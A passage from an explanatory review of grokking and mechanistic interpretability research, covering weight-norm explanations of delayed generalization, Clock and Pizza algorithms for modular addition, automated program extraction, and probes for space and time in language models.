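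The 40% figure, however, applies only to very small tables. Tian (2025) proved in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* that for modular addition with M numbers, roughly M log M of the M² examples are enough to preserve the features that generalize. The necessary share therefore falls as M grows, as it did in Tian's experiments. Counting equations for plain addition with p numbers also suggests that the share falls. There are only 2p − 1 possible answers, so 3p − 3 training sums always give at least p − 2 equations, though some may be redundant. That is 27 of 55 sums for p = 10, but only 297 of 5,050 for p = 100.

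Tian also explains why memorization comes first. At first only the output layer learns, and it fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. After that, the error signal that reaches the hidden layer carries information about the right answers, and the neurons there start to learn useful patterns. In an experiment with M = 71 and 40% of the data, networks grokked with a little weight decay but not without it.

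A grokked network can go back to memorizing if researchers keep training it on too little data, which *When Data Falls Short* (2025) calls "ungrokking". The effective theory can't account for this, because in that theory evenly spaced vectors have no gaps whatever the training set, so nothing would ever move them again. Tian's theory covers this case too, because it allows a shortage of data to make the useful features unstable.

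Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derived boundaries between phases, which Liu and colleagues had only mapped. They start from the fact that weight decay keeps pulling a network's outputs toward zero, so some error remains even when every training answer is right. For a two-layer network, the share of a pattern that remains as error is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ is how strongly the network can currently adjust its output along that pattern. If Λ is 18λ, the share is 10%. If Λ is only 2λ, it is half. The leftover error continues to drive training and strengthens patterns that the task needs. Pracher and colleagues predict that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), so halving either one doubles it.

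Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, and the delays followed this rule. The delays in 1,890 transformers did too, even though the derivation doesn't strictly cover transformers. But the researchers fitted the constants that set the boundaries, and they point out that some linear models, which learn no features, follow the same rule. Their theory also requires weight decay, which the million-step run that made grokking famous didn't use.

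Other researchers explain grokking mainly by the size of the network's weights, as Tegmark's group did within months in *Omnigrok* (2022). *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead treats memorization as a state the network is stuck in until random noise in training eventually moves it out. If so, smaller batches, which are noisier, should shorten the delay before the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their toy model, but Power and colleagues found that such noise helped their transformers generalize.

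In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied which tables a network can complete at all, rather than the delay before it generalizes. The tables were Latin squares, in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, as in a sudoku. The researchers proved that a network trained on any fixed share of a large enough addition-like table will generalize if it has the smallest weights that fit the training data comfortably. By contrast, no learner can reliably fill in the rest of a random Latin square. In experiments, they scrambled the labels of addition modulo 97, which hides the pattern from a human reader but leaves the underlying structure intact. All 30 networks trained on these tables generalized, while 24 networks trained on unstructured tables fitted their training data but got less than 0.2% of the test cases right.

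This supports the claim by Liu and colleagues that generalization comes from structure in the data, without relying on their assumption about the decoder. The same runs give less support to their formula for the learning time, because λ₃ depends only on the training set, while about 93% of the variation in when the scrambled-addition networks generalized came from the random seed used in training.

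## Does the size of the weights explain delayed generalization?

The effective theory predicts how long a network's vectors take to line up, but it doesn't explain why the network fits its training data so much earlier. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed an explanation of the delay that doesn't depend on arithmetic. If a network's weights are too large, it can fit its training data quickly, but it generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk them. Later experiments confirmed that the size of the weights can control the length of the delay, but they also produced networks that grokked while their weights were growing.

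### Why large weights would cause a delay

The usual measure of size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The small distance network described earlier has six weights of 1 or −1, so its norm is √6, or about 2.4.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks at a range of fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The networks could fit the training data only above a critical norm, w_c, so a chart of training loss against norm looks like an L. Test loss was lowest near w_c and higher on both sides, like a U. Above w_c, a network can therefore have almost no training loss but high test loss.

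A network that starts there, at norm w₀, quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. After that the training loss hardly pushes on the weights, and weight decay does most of the moving. If η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay, each step multiplies the norm by 1 − ηγ. After t steps,

w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−ηγt), so the wait is t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ).

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the norm falls by 0.1% per step. A network that starts at twice the critical norm reaches it in about 693 steps, and one that starts at four times the critical norm takes about 1,386. If the weight decay is 0.01, the first network needs about 69,300 steps, and with no weight decay it never reaches the critical norm.

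The formula did well in simple tests. In one, a small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. When its weights started at twice their usual size, its time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while its time to fit the training data didn't change. When the weights started at half their usual size, the network generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the inverse relation held across roughly two orders of magnitude.

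### Producing grokking and removing it

To produce grokking on ordinary data, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark enlarged the starting weights and used little training data, as in the earlier experiment on handwritten digits. The method worked again on the digits. On 1,000 movie reviews, a network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted the training set within 100 steps and began to generalize after about 1,000, though less abruptly than on the digits. In a network predicting a property of molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps.

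The molecule network had no weight decay, so by the formula it should never have generalized. The researchers inferred that something else in training was acting like weight decay. Networks trained on the digits with very low weight decay also generalized sooner than the formula predicted, which suggests something similar.

Networks trained on arithmetic grok even when their weights start at the usual size. *Omnigrok* attributes this to how the network represents the numbers. The decoder has to learn on the order of p² cases if the vectors for p numbers are badly arranged, but only about p if they are evenly spaced. Memorizing therefore takes larger weights than generalizing. In the transformer, the weight norm rose during memorization, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When the researchers started the transformer at 80% of its usual norm and held it there, training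 and test accuracy rose almost together.

This last experiment is the paper's best evidence because it changes the norm on the task where grokking was first seen. But it doesn't explain why the norm should matter.

### What the norm does during training

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, pointed out a problem with the idea of a good range of norms. If you double every weight in the distance network, you multiply every output by four. Many larger networks behave similarly. A classifier picks the answer with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest. If such a network can give a set of answers at one norm, it can give the same answers at any other norm. The norm must therefore matter through its effect on training.

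They proved that, with large starting weights and small weight decay, a network changes abruptly at a time near

(1/λ) ln α,

where λ is the weight decay and α is the scale of the starting weights. This is essentially *Omnigrok*'s formula. Before that time, the weights shrink but keep nearly the same direction, so the network can only recombine the features it started with. Afterwards the direction changes and the network learns new ones. In one test, a model had to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries within about 10 steps, but took about a million to get the rest right. The theory predicts that in the early phase it fills the gaps with zeros.

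Lyu and colleagues also built a case in which the early solution generalized better. The network reached 100% test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50% with further training, which they called "misgrokking". Shrinking the weights can evidently move a network from one kind of solution to another, but which kind generalizes better depends on the data.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, describe the same change and argue that large weights are only one way to delay it. In "lazy" training, the weights barely move and the network keeps its original features, whereas in "rich" training it learns new ones. As a toy example, suppose a network's output is αw², where w is its only weight and α is a fixed multiplier, and the output has to rise by 1. If α = 1 and w = 1, the weight must grow by 41%. If w = 10 instead, it only has to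 grow by 0.5%, so training is lazy. The weight also grows by only 0.5% if w = 1 and α = 100, so training can be lazy without large weights.

Kumar and colleagues therefore took *Omnigrok*'s digit and imitation tasks, kept the starting weights the same, and changed only the multiplier on the output. Lowering it removed the grokking. The multiplier also controlled grokking in a transformer learning modular addition. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs also removes grokking. The results on *Omnigrok*'s tasks are a serious problem for the claim that the norm is fundamental, because the grokking disappeared without any change to the starting norm.

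### The cost of memorizing

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind give the norm another role. They suppose that a network contains one circuit, or internal mechanism, that memorizes and another that generalizes. Training rewards higher scores for the right answers, while weight decay penalizes the norm needed to produce them. In the long run, the network should therefore rely on the circuit that produces the same scores with a smaller norm. It memorizes first because the memorizing circuit is faster to learn.

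The weight norm a network needs to memorize its training data grows with the number of examples, while the norm it needs to represent a rule stays the same. Suppose the rule needs a norm of 30, while memorizing needs 20 for 1,000 examples and 40 for 3,000. Weight decay then favors memorizing with 1,000 examples and the rule with 3,000. The critical amount of data, where the two norms are equal, lies somewhere in between.

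Varma and colleagues used this to predict an effect they named ungrokking. They trained transformers on every sum modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell from very high to nearly zero, and the threshold hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted. They also trained 200 networks on amounts of data near the threshold. At least six showed delayed but only partial generalization, and one of these ended at 83% test accuracy.

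Few explanations of grokking have led to such specific predictions. But this one depends on weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect that something else about gradient descent favors the efficient circuit.

### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm increased.

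Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why this is so hard to achieve with the usual classification loss. That loss depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer, which is calculated from the exponentials of its scores. If the right answer scores 1 and the only other answer scores 0, the probability is 73%. Doubling both scores raises it to 88% without changing the network's answer. Once a network gets every training example right, it can therefore keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its weights.

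Eventually the right answer's lead grows too large for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. When the lead is about 17 points, each alternative adds e^(−17), or roughly 0.00000004, to a sum that starts at 1. At standard precision the sum can round back to 1, which makes the loss exactly zero, and the right answer then contributes nothing to learning. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse". *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from underflow, a related failure in which numbers become too small for the computer to store.

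Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a much slower-growing function to prevent the collapse. A network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 had stayed at chance without weight decay. With the new function it grokked, still without weight decay, and its norm rose substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scaled the weights up or down. Networks then generalized without first overfitting, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

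That second experiment closely resembles *Omnigrok*'s, because removing the scaling part of small updates keeps the norm almost constant, much as rescaling the weights after every step does. Its result therefore fits both explanations, whereas the growing norm in the first experiment fits only the one by Prieto and colleagues. Their explanation doesn't cover *Omnigrok*'s handwritten-digit experiment, though, because those networks used squared error, which rises again if the outputs overshoot their targets.

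Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) showed in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that other penalties can replace weight decay. Ordinary weight decay favors solutions with a small sum of squares, which isn't always what a problem needs. For example, suppose you know only that x + 2y = 2 and that one of the two numbers is probably zero. Minimizing the sum of squares gives x = 0.4, y = 0.8, while minimizing the sum of absolute values gives x = 0, y = 1, which contains the expected zero.

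Notsawo and colleagues tried a larger version, with 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With a small penalty on absolute values, gradient descent fitted the measurements first and found the right numbers much later. Weight decay alone produced a sudden change in the test error but never found the right numbers. On addition modulo 97, the penalty on absolute values produced grokking while the ordinary norm rose. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). *Omnigrok*'s formula has the same dependence, so an inverse relation between delay and weight decay doesn't show that the ordinary norm explains the delay.

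### The lab's own revision

Tegmark's group soon had doubts about the norm too. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023; workshop title *Grokking as Simplification*) argues that the norm is a poor measure of complexity. Multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 200 and then by 0.03, but the first pair of weights has a norm of about 3.6 and the second a norm of about 200.

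Their replacement is the linear mapping number, which estimates how many separate linear rules it would take to imitate the network. They take two inputs, move from one to the other in a straight line, and check whether the output also changes in a straight line. If the inputs fall into ten equal groups and the output changes in a straight line only between inputs in the same group, the number is 10. For both pairs of weights above, the number is 1.

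They trained networks on addition modulo 31, on rearrangements of four objects, and on a task that compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. Between memorization and generalization, the linear mapping number fell steadily. Its relation to test loss was nearly linear, while the norm's was more complicated. On the binary task, the linear mapping number rose for a while after the network had generalized, changing direction at about 15 and 20. The researchers think the network was switching between three and four rules per digit.

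The linear mapping number describes what changes better than the size of the weights does, but it doesn't yet explain the delay any better. Only one layer of the network gave a useful signal on modular addition, and nobody tested whether changing the number directly would change the delay.

### Holding the norm at different values

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, ran the most direct test of the norm's role. They first trained small networks on addition modulo 59 without constraining the norm. The norm at which these networks grokked varied by only 1–2% as the amount of training data changed, so it looked like *Omnigrok*'s critical value. They then repeated the training, but after the networks had memorized the training data, they held the norm at different multiples of this value. The table gives the median number of steps until the networks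 generalized.

| Norm, relative to the free value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 | 587 |
| 100% | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 115% | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 130% | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, but up to 25% above the free value, each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the wait before generalization. At 130% of the free value and the lower learning rate, none had generalized by step 20,000, so stopping there would have made it look as if they never would. The right-hand side of *Omnigrok*'s U may partly result from stopping training too soon, although its experiments covered a much wider range of norms.

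Only a sustained change in the weight norm had much effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting with small weights didn't help either, because the norm drifted back. Holding the norm low worked no better than stronger weight decay, so the clearest evidence that the norm has an effect separate from weight decay is that generalization is delayed when the norm is high.

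The results also depend on the network's design. Many networks include layer normalization, which rescales activations and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. In a transformer with layer normalization, holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Without layer normalization, the steep relation returned. On another task, finding which few bits of a binary string determine the answer, high norms had no effect beyond that of weak weight decay.

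Researchers still disagree somewhat about the norm's role. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls its causal role unclear and, as Truong and colleagues summarize it, emphasizes the size of each update relative to the weights. Truong and colleagues reply that the learning rate had much less effect than the norm. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a larger norm also makes the same update relatively smaller. Some of the same researchers had reported in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) that the immediate signal of coming generalization is a change in how the network represents its data, rather than in its norm. Both findings can be true if the norm affects how fast the representation changes.

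### Language models

In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models. Grokking is hard to study in these models partly because they are trained on most of their text only a few times, and the text has no natural division into training and test examples. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, got around this by using pairs of sentences that differ on a single point of grammar. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and its relevant context. They counted the pair as seen if that phrase occurred in the stretch of training text they examined, and as unseen if it didn't. On all five grammatical phenomena they studied, the model generalized to the unseen pairs only after a delay.

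This is evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show what causes it. Most language models use some form of normalization, so the experiments by Truong and colleagues give little reason to expect the total weight norm of these models to control the delay.

*Omnigrok*'s strong claim that grokking happens because the weight norm has to fall into a good range is wrong as a general explanation. But there is good evidence that larger weights delay generalization on modular arithmetic in small networks without normalization, probably because they keep the network relying on its early features. In these networks, changing the output scale, the loss function or the penalty can also lengthen the delay or remove it. Outside those conditions, a falling norm often accompanies generalization under weight decay without causing it.

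## Does one task lead to one algorithm?

There is more than one way to do modular addition, although the grokking experiments treat it as a single rule that a network either learns or doesn't. This variety matters for the lab's hope of rewriting networks as readable programs. If every network trained on a task used the same method, researchers would only have to work it out once.

### Adding by rotation

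Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the sums. It places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the steps for 9 + 5 would be:

1. Give each number an angle of 30° per hour, and store the angle's cosine and sine. The number 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).
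2. Combine them with the trigonometric identities for adding angles. The new cosine is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5, and the new sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87. This is the point at 60°.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(60° − 30° × c). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8. The highest score wins.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than the runner-up. With 113 numbers on one circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Networks widen the gap by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. If successive numbers on a second circle are 150° apart, 1 and 3 score −0.87 there. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, on which successive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places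 apart. Researchers call this spacing the circle's frequency.

The formula in step 3, summed over the five circles, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Interventions also supported the formula. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 multiplies the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer with fixed attention, which can only add the two numbers' vectors before its neurons process them. The network still learned addition modulo 59. The researchers called the rotation method the Clock and this network's method the Pizza.

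The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is halfway from the center to 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1 it is at 1 o'clock, and for 12 and 2 it is slightly inside 1 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite slices of the disk.

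To find the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Seven o'clock is 210°, and 420° is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. This takes no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the distance network described earlier. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the score for answer c is about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

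The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.5 for 9 + 5 but 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other. 9 + 3 has the same midpoint as 10 + 4, so the two sums can't be told apart on this circle. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite ones cause a similar problem. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three got 100%.

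"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The responses match in the Pizza, where only the sum of the vectors matters, and usually differ in the Clock, where each number's effect depends on the other number. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are, as it does in the Pizza.

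| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the numbers | Adds their angles | Takes their midpoint |
| Operation it needs | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Gradient symmetricity in an example network | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance in the same network | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers whose attention ranged from fixed to ordinary. As attention became stronger, one-layer networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention.

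These results cover only a minority of the networks. By a strict measure, 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only about 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of how these other networks work for later.

### Which circles survive

Even networks that use circles don't all use the same ones. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible frequencies, each with its own circle, and random starting vectors contain a little of each. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Tegmark's group, found that only three to five circles usually survive training. It compares the circles to species competing for limited resources. More circles survived when the numbers had longer vectors. Without weight decay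 all the circles survived, but the network failed to generalize.

A circle's initial strength correlated strongly with its survival rate (0.85). When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time. A simple classifier that used each circle's early strength and growth identified which circles survived with 83.8% accuracy. The circles also depend on each other. The trained network failed with one circle, still had a high loss with two, and needed three to bring the loss near zero.

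To describe these interactions, they fitted linear equations in which each circle's strength x_i changes according to the strengths of the others:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij x_j + b_i.

A positive α_ij means that circle j helps circle i grow, and a negative α_ij means that circle j hinders it. The equations matched the circles' growth and decline well even with most coefficients set to zero. But the researchers fitted the coefficients to completed training runs, so the equations summarize those runs compactly rather than predict which circles will survive.

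He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, have since proved part of this account for simplified two-layer networks. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that wins tends to be the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output weights are best aligned. Different frequencies can win in different neurons, and in a network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23, each of the 11 frequencies remained in at least one neuron. Even with every frequency present, the Pizza's weakness remains. For 9 + 5, the paper's formula gives the highest score to the right answer, 14, but it also gives scores about half as high to 18 and 10, which are twice 9 and twice 5.

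### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They examined the values entering the first layer of neurons. These values should form a circle in a Clock and a filled disk in a Pizza. Both kinds, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced a disk. After repeating the analysis on hundreds of networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

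Their evidence about this first step is strong, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical. In their data, gradient symmetricity still distinguished networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention fairly well, though not in every case. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that responded to the sum of the angles, which requires multiplication. The outputs that Nanda and colleagues measured are also hard to reconcile with a pure Pizza. The Clock's formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's scores, but it could explain at most 8/π², or 81%, in a pure Pizza's scores because of the Pizza's extra factor. A mixture of the two methods fits these results better than either one alone.

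*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both. It compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the answer to 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, so it must be 2, the only number below 12 that does both. A circle with steps of 120° gives the first remainder, and one with steps of 90° gives the second. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be divided into exact groups like this, so each circle can only narrow the answer to numbers that sit close together on it, and several circles together single out one. In Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

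So the number of algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. The abstract description covers what the networks share, but it doesn't predict that a network using the Pizza algorithm will do poorly on nearly opposite numbers. Anyone checking a network for errors would need the more detailed description.

The choice of coordinates also matters. Modular multiplication had looked messier than addition because networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that it looked messy because it was analyzed with a tool meant for addition. For example, modulo 13, every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2. Since 8 = 2³ and 6 = 2⁵ (modulo 13), their product is 2⁸, or 9. A network can therefore multiply numbers by adding their exponents on a 12-hour clock.

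### Turning networks into programs

It took experts to recover these algorithms. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole job with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next. MIPS does the following:

1. It looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
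2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form without changing what the network does.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label them with bits or whole numbers. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, each is 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It searches for short formulas that connect the labels, partly with the solver from AI Feynman, and writes them out as a Python program.

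The second step can make a big difference. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read, the program before simplification was full of constants such as 483 and −187. Afterward, it just stored five numbers and added them. For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labeled with an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds column by column, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues then formally proved that it works for all binary numbers, though they had to do the proof by hand.

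MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess each program from examples, solved 30. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The 30 failures are more informative, because Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. In each failure, the network had a working method that MIPS couldn't extract. Sometimes noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the table of states, so no exact formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information in continuous values instead of separate states. MIPS recovered a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. This is a poor record for a method that assumes networks contain tidy programs, because a programmer could solve these tasks in a few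 lines of code.

### One network, several explanations

Even a successful extraction may not show how the original network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One task was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can check that at least one input is true but not both, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, two different algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly, each at several locations. Many parts of the network could also do the task on their own.

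This goes further than the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, because here incompatible explanations fit a single network. The richer behavior of larger networks might rule out more explanations, but these networks also have many more places where an explanation could match.

How much this matters depends on what the extracted program is for. In the lab's most ambitious plan, a verified program replaces the network. That program has to be correct but not unique, so the main obstacle is that extraction fails too often, even on small tasks. Keeping the network and using the program to predict its behavior in new situations is harder, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different behavior on the next input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are hopeful that networks contain explanations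 people can extract and understand, but they argue that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is true.

If different models share a method, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share a method without first describing it. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they can't detect a difference, the pair's score is close to 1.

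They tried this on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four methods that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those and the two that count. They then tested language models completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to share a method, so studying the smaller one might be enough for this task. To make the variants, however, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier research that had found which parts of these models do the task.

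## Do language models contain maps and timelines?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside language models. They chose a structure that anyone would recognize because a model trained on ordinary text, unlike a network trained on modular addition, has no single task that tells researchers in advance what it must compute. They found that a linear probe can roughly estimate a place's coordinates from a model's activations at its name. Researchers still disagree about how much of this map is in the model and how much the probe supplies. There is fairly good evidence that models use what they encode about dates, but much less that they use coordinates.

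### Reading coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is one name's activation, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with 8,192 weights per coordinate to memorize its training examples. The table gives R² on names outside the training set for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

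| Names | Number | Target | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
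| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons did hardly better than linear probes on any dataset and clearly worse on New York, so a fixed direction captures nearly everything that either kind of probe could find. Scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then leveled off, and larger models scored higher. Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little difference, so the model apparently computes this information whether or not it is asked to.

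### Could the probe build the map from country labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious objection themselves. Suppose the activations contain only a yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could still predict latitude as

62 × Norway + 27 × Egypt + 0 × Kenya + …,

where each country's name stands for 1 if the place is there and 0 if it isn't. This probe would put both Oslo and Tromsø at 62 degrees, although Tromsø is almost ten degrees farther north. The model would encode only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates used to fit it.

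Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz, whose work with word lists came up earlier, calculated that giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than Llama-2-70B's 0.911, so that score doesn't rule out a probe that relies only on country labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then used it to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out US states raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to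 chance. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to put it in the right direction from the average location, but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this only weak evidence for a map, because labels for larger regions could produce the same result. If the model had a "Nordic" label, a probe could learn the region's location from Sweden and Finland and put Norway nearby. A missing century is even easier to place, because the centuries on either side are still in the training data.

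In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered texts by date without training a probe. They took a few early and a few late texts, subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's, and ranked the remaining texts along the resulting direction. This put US presidential speeches in fairly accurate chronological order. A few examples contain little information about history, so the order must come mostly from the embeddings. But speeches from the same years also mention the same people and events, which could explain some of the order.

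### What word lists recover

Barenholtz reran the probes for world places and historical figures using static word vectors instead of activations. These vectors contain plenty of hints about location. For example, the vectors for names of eastern places are similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places are closer to the vectors for "ucla" and "purdue".

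He also tried a stronger kind of list, with one for each Wikipedia article. Each list reflects the words around links to its article, so London in England and London in Ontario no longer share one. The table compares both kinds of list with two language models, using only the names that have an article list.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
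|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word lists (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One list per article | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
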